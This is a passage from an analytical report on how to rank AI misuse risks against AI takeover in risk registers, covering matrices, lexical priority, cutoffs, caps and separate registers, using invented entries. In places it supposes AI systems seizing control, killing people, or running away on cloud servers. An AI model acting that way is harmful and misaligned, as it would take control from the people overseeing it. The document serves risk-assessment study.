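The British government also has to compare very different kinds of disaster, most of which have nothing to do with AI. The newest edition of its public register, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), appeared on 14 July. It contains 95 entries, including pandemics, power cuts, floods and terrorist attacks. For each one, officials describe a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version once they have excluded highly unlikely extremes. They then place it on a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of impact. The likelihood levels, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), are:

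| Level | Chance of the scenario |
|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | Over 25% |

Each boundary is about five times the one below it. The chance is estimated over two years for malicious risks, because those threats can change quickly, and over five years for all other risks.

Impact runs from minor to catastrophic and covers seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, people's behaviour, security, international order and the environment. For the 2023 edition, the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* describes scoring each dimension from 0 to 5 and combining the scores. In the 2026 guide, the most severe consequences drive the result, which is closer to the rule in the Delphi study. Both the impact and likelihood scales are logarithmic, so each step up in impact multiplies the harm. The top impact level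 has no upper limit. In the 2023 edition, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*, catastrophic risks were those associated with more than 1,000 deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage. The 2026 edition rates a pandemic as catastrophic, with a likelihood of 5% to 25%.

Misuse fits easily into this register, which has entries for cyber attacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. According to the guide, AI can make cyber attacks faster and enable more people to carry them out. The government classes AI itself as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge like climate change, and assesses it by a separate method instead of placing it on the grid. The officials responsible for each acute risk, such as an attack or a flood, must then explain how chronic risks could make that acute risk worse.

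In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), the minister's written answer, did not commit to this, but said that the science and technology department keeps an AI risk register that includes those scenarios. The British government therefore lists loss of control as a risk but does not place it on the grid it uses to compare risks such as a biological attack and a flood.

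### How a matrix reverses the ranking

The UK government plots its risks without multiplying the levels, but many organisations with a risk matrix multiply them. The next table applies the UK's likelihood levels to the yearly chances in the invented register and takes severity from the Delphi scale. The hospital attack reaches severity level 4 because of its $8 billion in losses, and the other two entries are at level 5.

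| Invented entry | Likelihood level | Severity level | Score | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | 5 | 4 | 20 | 246 |
| Biological misuse | 2 | 5 | 10 | 5,000 |
| AI takeover | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 million |

The matrix ranks the three entries in the reverse order of their expected fatalities. If an organisation coloured scores of 15 or more red and scores of 5 or less green, the hospital attack would be red and possible human extinction would be green.

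Biological misuse ranks above takeover because severity is capped at level 5. A takeover kills a thousand times as many people on average, but both entries are at the cap, so only likelihood can separate them. Biological misuse has the higher likelihood level, so any formula that gives higher scores to higher levels will put it first.

The hospital attack comes top because the scoring multiplies ranks as if they were measurements. The cap is not the cause, since this entry is below it. The numbers 1 to 5 put the bands in order but do not measure the distance between them. The hospital attack is three levels above biological misuse for likelihood and one level below it for severity, so multiplying the levels gives it the higher score. But the three levels here mean it is 120 times as likely, while the one level means it is about 2,400 times less harmful. Adding the levels gives 9, 7 and 6,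 which still puts the hospital attack first.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of risks, partly because it gives the same rating to risks of very different sizes. He also proposed a minimum standard, weak consistency, which requires every risk in the top category to be larger than every risk in the bottom one. The coloured matrix above fails this standard. Cox found that matrices do worst when frequent harms are small and rare harms are large, and that they can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. AI risks follow that pattern closely, with fraud and hacking at the frequent, small end and takeover at the rare, large end.

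The UK register adds another arbitrary feature by assessing malicious risks over two years and accidents over five. Biological misuse is malicious, so it would be rated on its two-year chance of 0.5%, which is level 2. It is unclear whether a takeover counts as malicious. If it does, its two-year chance is just under 0.2%, or level 1, and it scores 5. If it counts as an accident, its five-year chance is about 0.5%, or level 2, and it scores 10, the same as biological misuse. The 2015 edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, put accidents and natural hazards on one matrix and deliberate threats on another, because the likelihood scales were not directly comparable.

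The matrix's lowest likelihood level has no lower bound, so a takeover with a one in ten million chance would score 5, the same as one with a 0.1% chance. Analysts therefore don't have to argue over a probability they can't know, but evidence that takeover is ten thousand times less likely would not lower its score.

The UK's grid is still a reasonable tool for the government's purpose, which is to plan for consequences that many emergencies share, such as a loss of electricity or a surge in hospital patients. Once an emergency is large enough, a local planner would do much the same things whatever the death toll. But a developer choosing between a filter on biology questions and better monitoring of AI agents needs to know how far apart the two risks are, and the grid discards that information.

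### Extending the scale to extinction

The obvious fix is to add severity levels up to extinction. A simple version sets the level to the number of digits in the death toll. The hospital attack counts as 820 deaths, so it is level 3. The biological attack, with 2,000,000 deaths, is level 7. A takeover kills 2,000,000,000 people on average, so it is level 10, the same as extinction.

Adding levels is not enough if the organisation keeps multiplying. With the UK's likelihood levels, the scores become 15, 14 and 10, and the hospital attack still ranks first.

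Levels that stand for logarithms should be added, because an entry's expected deaths are its probability *p* times its death toll *N*, and log(*p* × *N*) = log *p* + log *N*. Adding works well only if a step in likelihood is the same multiple as a step in severity, so the likelihood levels should also rise by factors of ten: level 5 for 10% or more, level 4 for 1% to 10%, level 3 for 0.1% to 1%, and so on down.

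| Invented entry | Severity level | UK likelihood level × severity | Tenfold likelihood level + severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | 3 | 5 × 3 = 15 | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| Biological misuse | 7 | 2 × 7 = 14 | 3 + 7 = 10 |
| AI takeover | 10 | 1 × 10 = 10 | 3 + 10 = 13 |

Adding the levels puts takeover first and the hospital attack last. Multiplying them would still be wrong even if each level on both scales were ten times the one below. A 10% chance of 10,000 deaths and a 0.01% chance of 10 million deaths both come to 1,000 expected deaths. Their levels add up to 10 in both cases, but the products are 25 and 16, so multiplying gives the rarer, larger disaster a lower score even though the expected deaths are equal.

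The repaired matrix agrees with expected fatalities because it calculates the same quantity on a logarithmic scale and rounds it. Without rounding, the logarithms for the three entries add up to 2.4, 3.7 and 6.3, which are the logarithms of 246, 5,000 and 2 million. The repair therefore has the same weaknesses as that method, including its dependence on a takeover probability that nobody can measure. The analyst must also average the deaths before counting the digits. Averaging the levels instead, with 10 for the quarter of takeovers that kill everyone and 0 for the rest, gives 2.5, which is below the level for the hospital attack.

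Readers may also misunderstand the totals. Each extra point stands for a factor of about ten, but a 13 beside a 10 looks like a risk that is 30% larger. Writing "about 1,000 times larger" next to the totals would help, although rounding makes that figure approximate, and the unrounded figure is 400.

The levels are most useful for harms that people can judge only roughly. A committee may never agree whether a permanent loss of human control is as bad as 20 million deaths or 80 million, but both numbers have eight digits, so it can enter level 8 either way. The takeovers in which nobody dies have a yearly chance of 0.075%, which is likelihood level 2, so their total is 10. Biological misuse also totals 10, but at 80 million death-equivalents those takeovers are 12 times as bad in expectation. Two entries with the same total can differ by a factor of almost 100, and an entry can be up to ten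 times worse than one whose total is a point higher. Only a gap of two points or more guarantees that the entry with the higher total is worse, so the analyst has to compare closer entries using the unrounded estimates.

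## Ranking existential outcomes above all others

If a register ranks entries by expected fatalities or a weighted score, enough small harms can always outweigh human extinction. Lexical priority rules this out by ranking entries first by their chance of an existential outcome, and considering other harm only when those chances are equal. Words in a dictionary are ordered the same way, with later letters mattering only when the earlier ones match.

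The rule ranks the three invented entries in the same order as expected fatalities does. AI takeover comes first, and its full probability of 0.1% a year counts as existential because people lose control permanently even when nobody dies. The other two entries, as written, contain no existential outcomes, so the rule ranks them by expected deaths, with biological misuse second at 5,000 and cyber misuse third at 246. Under this rule, analysts also don't have to decide how many deaths a permanent loss of control is equivalent to. The two methods give different results when an organisation has to divide a budget.

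### The case for putting existential risk first

The idea owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which argues against it, traces it to his 2003 paper. There he wrote that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who add up everyone's welfare and are neutral about risk. He also proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, short for maximising the probability of an OK outcome. Under this rule, people acting for the general good should make an existential catastrophe as unlikely as they can.

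The argument rests mostly on future generations. If we count everyone who would have lived later among the lives lost to extinction, the total depends on how long humanity would otherwise have lasted. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) estimates the number of future people, assuming a constant population of 11 billion and lifespans of 80 years. The last column below shows how many lives reducing the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would be worth on each view.

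| Lives that count | Number lost to extinction | Value of a one-in-a-trillion cut |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8 billion | 0.008 lives |
| The next 87,000 years | 12 trillion | 12 lives |
| The next million years | 140 trillion | 140 lives |
| The next billion years | 140,000 trillion | 140,000 lives |

The 87,000-year figure comes from estimates of natural extinction risk. Species like ours have lasted roughly a million years, and the Earth will become uninhabitable in about a billion years.

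The first row is the right one for people who think it is no loss to anyone if a person never comes to exist, but they may still give extra weight to existential outcomes because they are irreversible. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes such risks as having features that make ordinary risk management ineffective. After a plane crash, investigators look for the fault and airlines fix it in their other planes. After extinction there is nobody to investigate, and after a takeover people may understand the fault but be unable to fix it. This is a good reason to act before there is an accident to learn from. But ordinary deaths are irreversible too, and people don't conclude that preventing one should take priority over everything else.

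### A strict rule and a very large weight

These arguments support giving existential outcomes great weight, which is different from giving them strict priority. Let *E* be the yearly chance of an existential outcome, *H* the expected deaths from everything else, and *W* the number of deaths one existential outcome counts as. An organisation that uses a weight tries to minimise *W* × *E* + *H*, while one that uses strict priority tries to minimise *E* and considers *H* only when choosing between options with exactly the same *E*.

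Suppose a developer can fund only one of two measures. One cuts the chance of takeover by one in a trillion, and the other ends biological misuse, preventing 5,000 expected deaths a year. With a weight, the takeover measure is better only if *W* is more than 5,000 trillion. On Kosonen's assumptions about population, that means treating a takeover as the loss of everyone who would live in the next 36 million years. With strict priority, the takeover measure is better however small the reduction in risk and however many lives the other measure would save.

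Bostrom's 2003 argument compares amounts of welfare, so it supports a large *W*. Taken literally, maxipok is strict because it mentions only the probability of an OK outcome, but Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb. A register that made it a fixed ranking rule would go further than his argument supports.

### Where strict priority sends the money

Under strict priority, the 5,000 expected deaths would matter only if both measures had exactly the same effect on existential risk, which almost never happens. Ending biological misuse might make governments slightly more stable and so cut the chance of takeover by half of one in a trillion. The takeover measure would still rank higher. If the side effect were two in a trillion, the biological measure would rank higher, but not because of the 5,000 lives. Misuse therefore gets no money for its own sake as long as any measure, however weak, could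 still reduce the risk of takeover.

Huemer (2010) gives a similar example about charity in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*. Suppose a donor believes that one artistic masterpiece is worth more than large improvements to any number of poor people's lives. Almost anyone has some tiny chance of producing a masterpiece if a patron pays for their training. Training artists could absorb every charitable donation in the world, so the poor would get nothing.

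The rule also makes every decision depend on the least reliable numbers in the register. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-trillion change in probability, yet a dispute about one could determine where a whole safety budget goes. Kosonen retells a story in which a stranger in a pub tells a customer that a secret group is preparing a disease that will end humanity. He says the brewery that supplies the pub also develops vaccines and needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill, so he asks the customer to buy him a pint. He is almost certainly lying, but a customer who gives strict priority to preventing extinction has to buy the pint unless they can think of a better way to use the £2 for that purpose.

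Strict priority violates the continuity axiom, one of four assumptions that together imply that a rational person maximises expected utility. Suppose *X* is better than *Y*, and *Y* is better than *Z*. Continuity requires that some gamble between *X* and *Z* is better than *Y*, and that another is worse. Let *X* be a year in which AI causes no deaths, *Y* a year in which it causes 5,000, and *Z* extinction. Continuity therefore implies that some chance of extinction is small enough to accept to save those 5,000 people. Under strict priority no chance is small enough, so no finite *W* can represent the rule. The rule can satisfy the other three axioms, which require that a person can compare any two options, that preferences don't run in circles, and that mixing the same third possibility into two options doesn't change which is better.

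Someone who believes in strict priority can reject continuity. If they think no number of ordinary deaths is as bad as the smallest added chance of extinction, they aren't misdirecting effort by their own standards. But few people seem to think this. If a hospital could save 5,000 patients by using an AI system that raised the chance of takeover by one in a trillion, most people would want the hospital to use it, and they would be accepting continuity.

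Huemer asks when an absolute priority should take effect, given that people rarely know for certain what an action will cause. The priority governs every decision if any chance above zero is enough to trigger it, and never applies if certainty is required. With a threshold in between, the answer depends on how people group their actions. Suppose the threshold is a one in a million chance of takeover, and a developer has two models to release, each with a 0.9 in a million chance and large benefits. Each release is below the threshold on its own, but a plan to release both exceeds it, at about 1.8 in a million.

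The threshold could apply to the total risk from a series of actions. Huemer objects that anyone who thinks punishing an innocent person is absolutely wrong would then have to reject criminal courts. Even if a country convicted people only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the threshold, it would almost certainly punish someone innocent over millions of trials. The standard of proof for one jury would also depend on the risks other juries had already taken. That is absurd for juries but less so for AI developers. Governments limit the total pollution from a group of factories, so one factory's allowance depends on the others', and a regulator could treat the risk of takeover the same way.

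Huemer prefers to give up infinite weight. If the certainty of doing something counts against an action with weight *W*, then a chance *p* of doing it counts with weight *p* × *W*. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues instead that lexical priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations, and *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* proposes a decision-theoretic version of the precautionary principle for severe environmental harm. Even a mathematically sound version of strict priority could allocate too little money to misuse risks.

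### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Giving existential outcomes a finite weight instead of strict priority does not fully remove the difficulty. For someone who counts lives over the next billion years, reducing the probability of existential catastrophe by one in a trillion is worth 140,000 lives, so it still ranks above ending biological misuse.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard this is to avoid. In its example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 99.9%, then one that gives 100 years with 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each swap seems worth making. After 50,000 swaps, her ticket promises an unimaginably long life but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies that night.

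Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of such choices has at least one of three unwelcome features: recklessness, timidity or non-transitivity. On a reckless theory, we should give up a sure thing, however good, for a tiny chance of something vastly better. On a timid theory, we should sometimes turn down an enormous improvement because it would slightly lower the chance of success. On a non-transitive theory, *A* can be better than *B*, and *B* better than *C*, although *A* isn't better than *C*. The same choice arises for harms. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson has argued for a close relative of recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. Russell (2021) explains in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* that this view implies that for every bad outcome, some extreme disaster is so bad that even a tiny chance of it is worse.

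A register can be timid if its severity scale levels off, so that each extra death adds less harm as the total rises. Beckstead and Thomas object that such views make a choice depend on events it cannot affect. Suppose a filter on biology questions would prevent 1,000 deaths. On such a scale, the filter would be worth less in a year when a distant war had killed 50 million people, although it would save the same 1,000 people.

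Since every theory here has a drawback, a developer is unlikely to find one that everyone accepts. A more practical reply is to ask how the analyst knows that the measure cuts the risk at all. If it is as likely to raise the chance of takeover by one in a trillion as to lower it by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero, however large *W* is. This reply works against minute claimed effects but not against the takeover entry, because 0.1% a year is small but far larger than the probabilities in these paradoxes.

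### Whether the stakes are that large

Counting billions of years assumes that humanity would survive the later centuries if it survived this one. Kosonen describes a simple model without that assumption, which the philosopher David Thorstad has used in criticising the case for existential risk reduction. Suppose each century of human life has value *v*, and each century has the same chance *r* of an existential catastrophe. If humanity survives this century, its future is worth

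*v* + (1 − *r*)*v* + (1 − *r*)²*v* + … = *v*/*r*.

Cutting this century's risk *r* by a fraction *f* lowers it by *f* × *r*. Multiplying that by the expected value of the future, *v*/*r*, gives a gain of *f* × *v*, where *v* is the value of one century. Even eliminating this century's risk is therefore worth only one extra century. A higher *r* means more danger to remove but a shorter future to protect, and the two effects cancel.

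Kosonen estimates that a century contains about 14 billion lives. If *r* is one in six, as the philosopher Toby Ord estimates for the next hundred years, an existential catastrophe would mean the loss of about 83 billion lives, roughly ten times the number of people alive today. The one-in-a-trillion cut in risk is then worth 0.08 lives, so ending biological misuse is far better.

The model depends on *r* staying the same. If the danger is high now and will be much lower later, surviving this century could secure a very long future. Thorstad argues that the danger probably won't follow this pattern. People who expect the arrival of very powerful AI to be a single dangerous transition have some reason to disagree, but nobody has evidence about the risk in the year 3000.

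How much a given sum reduces the risk matters as much as how many lives are at stake. Kosonen compares two uses for $10,000. A malaria charity would save about 2.5 lives, and work on AI safety would cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 billion. Even if only 83 billion lives are at stake, the AI work would save about 8 lives in expectation, more than the malaria charity. But the 1 in 10 billion figure assumes that $1 billion would remove 1% of a 0.1% risk, which Kosonen considers conservative but is a guess. If $1 billion would remove only 0.01% of the risk, the AI work would save 0.08 lives in expectation, and the malaria charity would do about 30 times as much good.

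*Beyond Existential Risk* accepts that the far future matters enormously but objects that maxipok can recommend the option with lower expected value. Suppose there is a 1% chance that terrorists will use advanced biological weapons to kill everyone this century. A strong world government would reduce that chance to zero, but its permanent authoritarian control would make the future 5% less valuable. Maxipok recommends the world government. If a good future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. An AI developer could face a smaller version of this choice if the surest way to prevent a takeover were to put all advanced AI under one company or one state.

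Maxipok would be a good guide if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible, because only the chance of a near-best future would then matter. Bostrom suggested that many reasonably good civilisations might eventually become near-best ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that a permanent dictator could choose almost any kind of society, and that groups with different values might divide up the available resources, which would leave the future somewhere in the middle. This objection also applies to giving existential outcomes a large finite weight if the register records only catastrophes. Someone who accepts the objection would still want to prevent takeovers, but would add a field for each planned measure's lasting side effects, good or bad.

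### Which outcomes qualify

If existential outcomes take strict priority, the definition of "existential" can decide the whole ranking. An AI takeover that everyone survives still qualifies if people permanently lose their prospects. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of an AI system that keeps some humans alive much as people conserve giant pandas. But the paper points out that someone who cared only about the survival of a civilisation that humans had started would not count even a takeover that killed everyone as existential, because the AI systems would carry that civilisation on.

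Misuse can also have existential outcomes. If 1% of the hypothetical biological attacks killed everyone, biological misuse would have a 1 in 40,000 yearly chance of an existential outcome. Under the usual definition, it would still rank below takeover, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Under the definition that counts only the end of civilisation, biological misuse would have absolute priority over takeover. A dictator who used AI to make a worldwide regime permanent would also cause an existential catastrophe, even though the AI would be doing exactly what the dictator wanted.

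Many cases of lost control are not existential because people recover from them, as they would from runaway agents on a company's cloud servers. Cases are harder to classify when nobody can tell how long the loss will last. Suppose AI systems take over the government of one country, and experts think there is a one in ten chance that people never get it back and that the systems go on to control the world. The takeover would be existential only if that one in ten outcome occurred.

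It therefore makes more sense to prioritize outcomes than whole entries. Each entry can have a field for its chance of ending in an existential outcome, so that the worst pandemics count along with takeovers. Strict priority would give the owners of every entry a strong incentive to overestimate that chance, since a one in a billion path to extinction would bring them more funding than a million ordinary deaths. A reviewer from outside the team should check the estimate.

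### Ignoring small probabilities

The three main ways to soften the rule are a cutoff, a cap and a tie-break. The table shows the result of each for the invented entries, first at the central estimate for takeover and then at the bottom of its plausible range.

| Rule | Takeover at 0.1% a year | Takeover at 0.001% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | Takeover gets everything | Takeover gets everything |
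| Cutoff at 1 in 10,000 a year | Takeover gets everything | Takeover drops out; biological misuse, then cyber misuse |
| Cap at 0.05% a year | Takeover gets everything until it is under the cap | Biological misuse, then cyber misuse |
| Tie-break within a factor of two | Takeover, biological misuse, cyber misuse | Takeover, biological misuse, cyber misuse |

With a cutoff, an organisation ignores existential outcomes whose probability is too low and gives the rest priority. Kosonen reports several proposed cutoffs. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a man of 56 would die on a given day, because reasonable people don't worry about that risk. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, and the contemporary philosopher Bradley Monton chose about 1 in 2 quadrillion. At the bottom of its range, takeover has a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, which is below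 Buffon's cutoff but above Condorcet's. A small increase in probability that took it past the cutoff would move it from getting none of the budget to getting all of it.

The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the outcomes. A takeover with a 0.1% chance per year has about a 1 in 365,000 chance on any given day. If the register had one entry per day, takeover would fall below both Buffon's cutoff and Condorcet's.

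Beckstead and Thomas describe a version without this flaw, tail discounting, in which the analyst orders all the outcomes from worst to best and ignores a fixed amount of probability at each end, except to break ties. Dividing the outcomes more finely doesn't change their order. In the invented register, extinction is the worst outcome and has a 0.025% yearly chance. Buffon's cutoff would remove 0.01 percentage points of that and leave 0.015, so if the analyst then used expected fatalities, takeover would score 1.2 million deaths instead of 2 million and still rank first. If extinction had a chance of 0.01% or less, it would disappear from the ranking. Kosonen argues that tail discounting would not normally ignore extinction, because there is a real chance of futures worse than extinction, and those would fill the tail instead. That argument doesn't apply to a register in which extinction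 is the worst possible harm.

Some people would apply the cutoff to the difference a measure makes, which would exclude the one-in-a-trillion cut in risk. Kosonen objects with the example of an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. Many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it, but together they would probably succeed. If each operator ignores tiny chances, nobody fires and the asteroid hits. Safeguards against takeover may be similar, with many teams and companies each making a small contribution.

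As a remedy, Kosonen suggests considering what everyone could achieve together. This may still not be enough if the cutoff is high. On the estimate above, $1 billion of AI safety work would cut the risk by 1 in 100,000, a reduction that Buffon's rule would still ignore. Applying the cutoff only to whole entries avoids the asteroid problem, but once takeover passes the cutoff, the one-in-a-trillion measure ranks first again. Neither version is a good way to divide a budget.

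### Capping the risk

A cap sets the highest chance of an existential outcome that the organisation will accept. Once the risk is within the cap, the organisation minimises other harm. Legal red lines can work in a similar way. If the cap is 0.05% a year and the chance of takeover is 0.1%, reducing that chance has strict priority until the organisation has halved it. After that, biological misuse comes first and cyber misuse second.

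The weakness of a simple cap is that reductions in risk below it earn no credit. Suppose the probability of takeover is already down to 0.04%, and a cheap measure would reduce it to 0.01%. That would prevent 600,000 expected deaths a year, but a measure that prevented one death from misuse would rank above it. The organisation can fix this by including deaths from existential outcomes in the harm it tries to minimise, and keeping the cap as an additional limit.

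A cap of this kind has to cover the whole industry. Ten developers that each ran a 0.05% risk would together create a risk of about 0.5%, which is Huemer's problem with thresholds. The cap must also state a period, since 0.05% a year adds up to almost 5% over a century. Nobody can verify compliance when plausible estimates of takeover risk range from a fiftieth of the cap to twenty times the cap, and a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to favour the low estimates. The cap is most useful for deciding whether to release a model, because a developer can meet it by waiting. It is less useful for dividing money between safeguards.

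### Breaking ties

The mildest rule ranks options by expected harm and gives priority to existential risk only when the options are nearly equal. If "nearly equal" means within a factor of two, the rule does not change the order of the three invented entries, which score 2 million, 5,000 and 246. It would move takeover into first place if takeover were at the bottom of its range, with 20,000 expected deaths, and biological misuse were at the top of its range, with 24,000.

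Comparing options two at a time can send this rule round in a circle. The expected deaths below include those from takeover.

| Invented measure | Expected deaths prevented | Of which from takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on biology questions | 1,000 | 0 |
| Better protection against theft of the model | 600 | 200 |
| Tighter limits on AI agents | 360 | 360 |

Protection against theft ranks above the filter because their totals are within a factor of two and theft protection does more against takeover. The limits on agents rank above protection against theft for the same reason. But the filter ranks above the limits, because its total of 1,000 is more than twice their 360. This is the non-transitivity that Beckstead and Thomas list among the unwelcome features.

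The organisation can avoid the circle by comparing every option with the one that prevents the most deaths. Only the filter and protection against theft come within a factor of two of the highest total, 1,000, so it chooses protection against theft. Oddly, this choice still depends on whether the filter is possible. If it were impossible, the highest total would be 600, the limits on agents would qualify, and the organisation would choose them over protection against theft, although neither measure had changed.

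A tie-break limits the possible loss. With a factor of two, the chosen measure always prevents at least half as many expected deaths as the best available, whereas strict priority can give up any number of lives for a change in risk too small to detect. People who think expected fatalities undercount future generations may find a tie-break too weak, but they can choose a larger factor or state a value for *W* that others can dispute.

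## Keeping separate registers side by side

Ranking by expected fatalities, weighted scores or lexical priority puts misuse and loss of control on one list, and each method needs a number or a rule that many people reject. Parallel registers avoid that dispute by keeping one list for misuse and another for loss of control. The three versions of this approach differ in how much the lists share.

Fully separate lists each have their own ranking method and limits, so nobody has to compare the top of one with the top of the other. The owner of the misuse list might rank entries by expected deaths, which would put the biological attack (5,000 a year) above the hospital attack (6). The owner of the loss-of-control list might rank entries by how hard it would be for people to regain control, which would put takeover above the runaway agents on a company's cloud servers. Most AI developers' safety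 frameworks work roughly this way.

A common severity floor sets the smallest harm that qualifies for either list. An organisation might choose 100 deaths, $1 billion in losses, or a loss of control that lasts more than a month. All three invented entries qualify, though the hospital attack qualifies only because of its $8 billion in losses. The floor prevents one owner from listing minor faults while the other lists only catastrophes. It does imply an exchange rate of $10 million a life, because it makes 100 deaths and $1 billion in losses equally worth listing, but that rate affects only harms close to the floor.

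The registers can also share a summary page, where their owners describe the most serious entries in the same columns without adding the columns up. The last column names the causes that entries have in common.

| Invented entry | Expected deaths per year (range) | Most deaths in one event | Expected financial loss per year | Yearly chance of permanent loss of control | Evidence | Common causes |
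|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | 6 (4 to 9) | 20 | $2.4 billion | None | Strong | Autonomous hacking, model theft |
| Biological misuse | 5,000 (1,000 to 24,000) | 2 million | Not estimated | None | Moderate | Skill with pathogens, model theft |
| AI takeover | 2 million (20,000 to 20 million) | 8 billion | Not estimated | 0.1% | Weak | Autonomous hacking, skill with pathogens, model theft |

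The *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* uses similar sheets for hazards such as hurricanes and cyber attacks. Each sheet gives low, best and high estimates of deaths and economic damage, both for an average year and for the worst single episode. It also grades the precision of the estimates by how many factors of ten they span. The sheets are based on the idea that people rank hazards differently because they define the hazards differently, know different facts, or disagree about how much each harm matters. A common sheet can remove the first two sources of disagreement so that leaders spend their time on the third.

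### Reasons to keep them apart

Misuse and loss of control need different experts. A biosecurity specialist can judge whether a 0.25% chance of an attack is a sensible estimate, but has no special knowledge of AI takeover. The safeguards also differ, and the staff who vet customers are rarely the ones who monitor AI agents. With separate registers, each owner can choose a scale that suits their evidence and work.

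Separate budgets also limit the damage from one bad estimate. If a developer divided its money in proportion to expected deaths, takeover would get 99.8% at the central estimate and 80% at the low end of the range. The takeover estimate, which is the least reliable number in the register, would therefore largely determine how much was left for misuse. Dividing money in proportion to risk is a poor rule anyway, because a large risk may be hard to reduce, but a merged list makes it tempting.

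Finally, separate registers don't require a developer to decide how many deaths a permanent loss of human control is equivalent to. If its leaders can't agree on that number, they can still rank the entries in each register and start work.

### What happened at the Department of Homeland Security

In the late 2000s, the US Department of Homeland Security was trying to compare the risks of floods, hurricanes and terrorism on a common scale. Congress asked for an outside review of its methods, and the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) concluded that merging widely disparate risks by a common metric "is not a practical goal" and is "likely to be inaccurate or misleading".

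The review committee was judging the methods of its day, and advised DHS not to attempt a merged assessment "at this time". It still recommended a comparative analysis, which sets risks side by side in whatever units suit each one, rather than an integrated analysis, which puts every risk on one metric.

The committee gave several reasons. Analysts can estimate the chance of a flood from long records of river levels, but a terrorist attack may have no precedent, and terrorists change their plans when defences change. The social effects of terrorism are hard to analyse, and the department's offices used different methods. A bank can express its risks as the amount of capital it needs to survive the worst outcomes, but DHS had no equivalent measure. The committee had also seen careless scoring in one briefing, where a high metal fence with barbed wire scored 71 for protection and a six-foot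 wooden fence scored 13, and none of the DHS staff could say whether the ratio meant anything.

These reasons apply only partly to AI. They support caution about merging a well-measured risk with a poorly measured one, but misuse includes risks of both kinds. The National Research Council used biological attacks as its example of a threat that is difficult to predict or even conceptualise. A register divided by data quality would therefore put cyber misuse in one list and biological misuse and takeover in the other.

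The committee was more hopeful about using a single model to compare measures than to compare risks. More laboratories and better-trained doctors, for example, help with both a biological attack and a natural epidemic.

DHS followed part of this advice in *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011), which covered 23 kinds of event, from hurricanes to nuclear terrorism. The assessment reported six kinds of harm separately, including deaths, economic costs and psychological distress, and put no dollar value on deaths. It gave no event a single overall score, because DHS thought combining all the harms was infeasible. But it did compare terrorist attacks with natural disasters numerically, at least roughly, although the committee had thought these risks too different to compare that way. The later documentation, *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2011* (2015), calls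 this comparison a central goal and accomplishment. The comparative findings are classified, so outsiders can't check how well it worked.

For its 2014 strategy review, DHS assessed 40 hazards. According to GAO's *Quadrennial Homeland Security Review* (2016), an audit for Congress, a classified document ranked them, but the published review did not. Former officials said they could not agree on what would make a risk high, medium or low. Officials also worried that a ranking might imply a need to move resources.

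Six DHS agencies told GAO that the published risk results had not affected how they allocated resources. One reason was the lack of a ranking, but some officials also found the results too general, and officials at three agencies did not know that the more detailed risk documents existed. DHS headquarters said it had used the results in its budget guidance, but GAO could not see enough of that guidance to check. The agencies kept setting priorities from their own analyses, and GAO concluded that DHS was missing a chance to reduce risk more efficiently.

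When researchers began work on the *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* in 2016, staff from across the department confirmed that it still had no common strategy for comparing different types of risk. GAO's *Quadrennial Homeland Security Review* (2025) found that the department's 2023 review again did not fully meet its legal duties to prioritise its missions and provide a budget plan for them. Congress, meanwhile, has asked for a wider range of risks to be assessed together. A 2022 law required an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks, and RAND (2024) covered AI, pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and climate change in a single report.

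### The comparison hidden in a budget

An organisation can keep separate registers, but both draw on the same money and many of the same staff. Suppose a developer gives $10 million to biological misuse and $10 million to takeover. As in the earlier screening example, the money for biological misuse cuts that risk by a tenth and prevents 500 expected deaths a year. Judged by expected deaths, the equal split is justified only if the other $10 million prevents as many, which requires cutting the takeover risk by 0.025%. Takeover deserves a larger share if the money cuts its risk by more than that, and a smaller share if it cuts it by less.

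This calculation assumes that every dollar spent on a list does the same amount of good, but the first dollars usually pay for the best measures. The developer should therefore compare the last million dollars spent on each list. If the last million for biological misuse prevents only 20 expected deaths, the last million for takeover has to cut that risk by just 0.001% to match it.

The developer's leaders may never have thought about these percentages. Suppose that, if asked, they would guess that spending $10 million would cut the takeover risk by 1%. At the register's central estimate, that would prevent 20,000 expected deaths, 40 times as many as the same sum prevents on the misuse list. To defend the equal split on the basis of harm, they would have to change one of their other beliefs. Each row of the table changes only one belief, except the last, which also assumes that nobody dies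 in a takeover.

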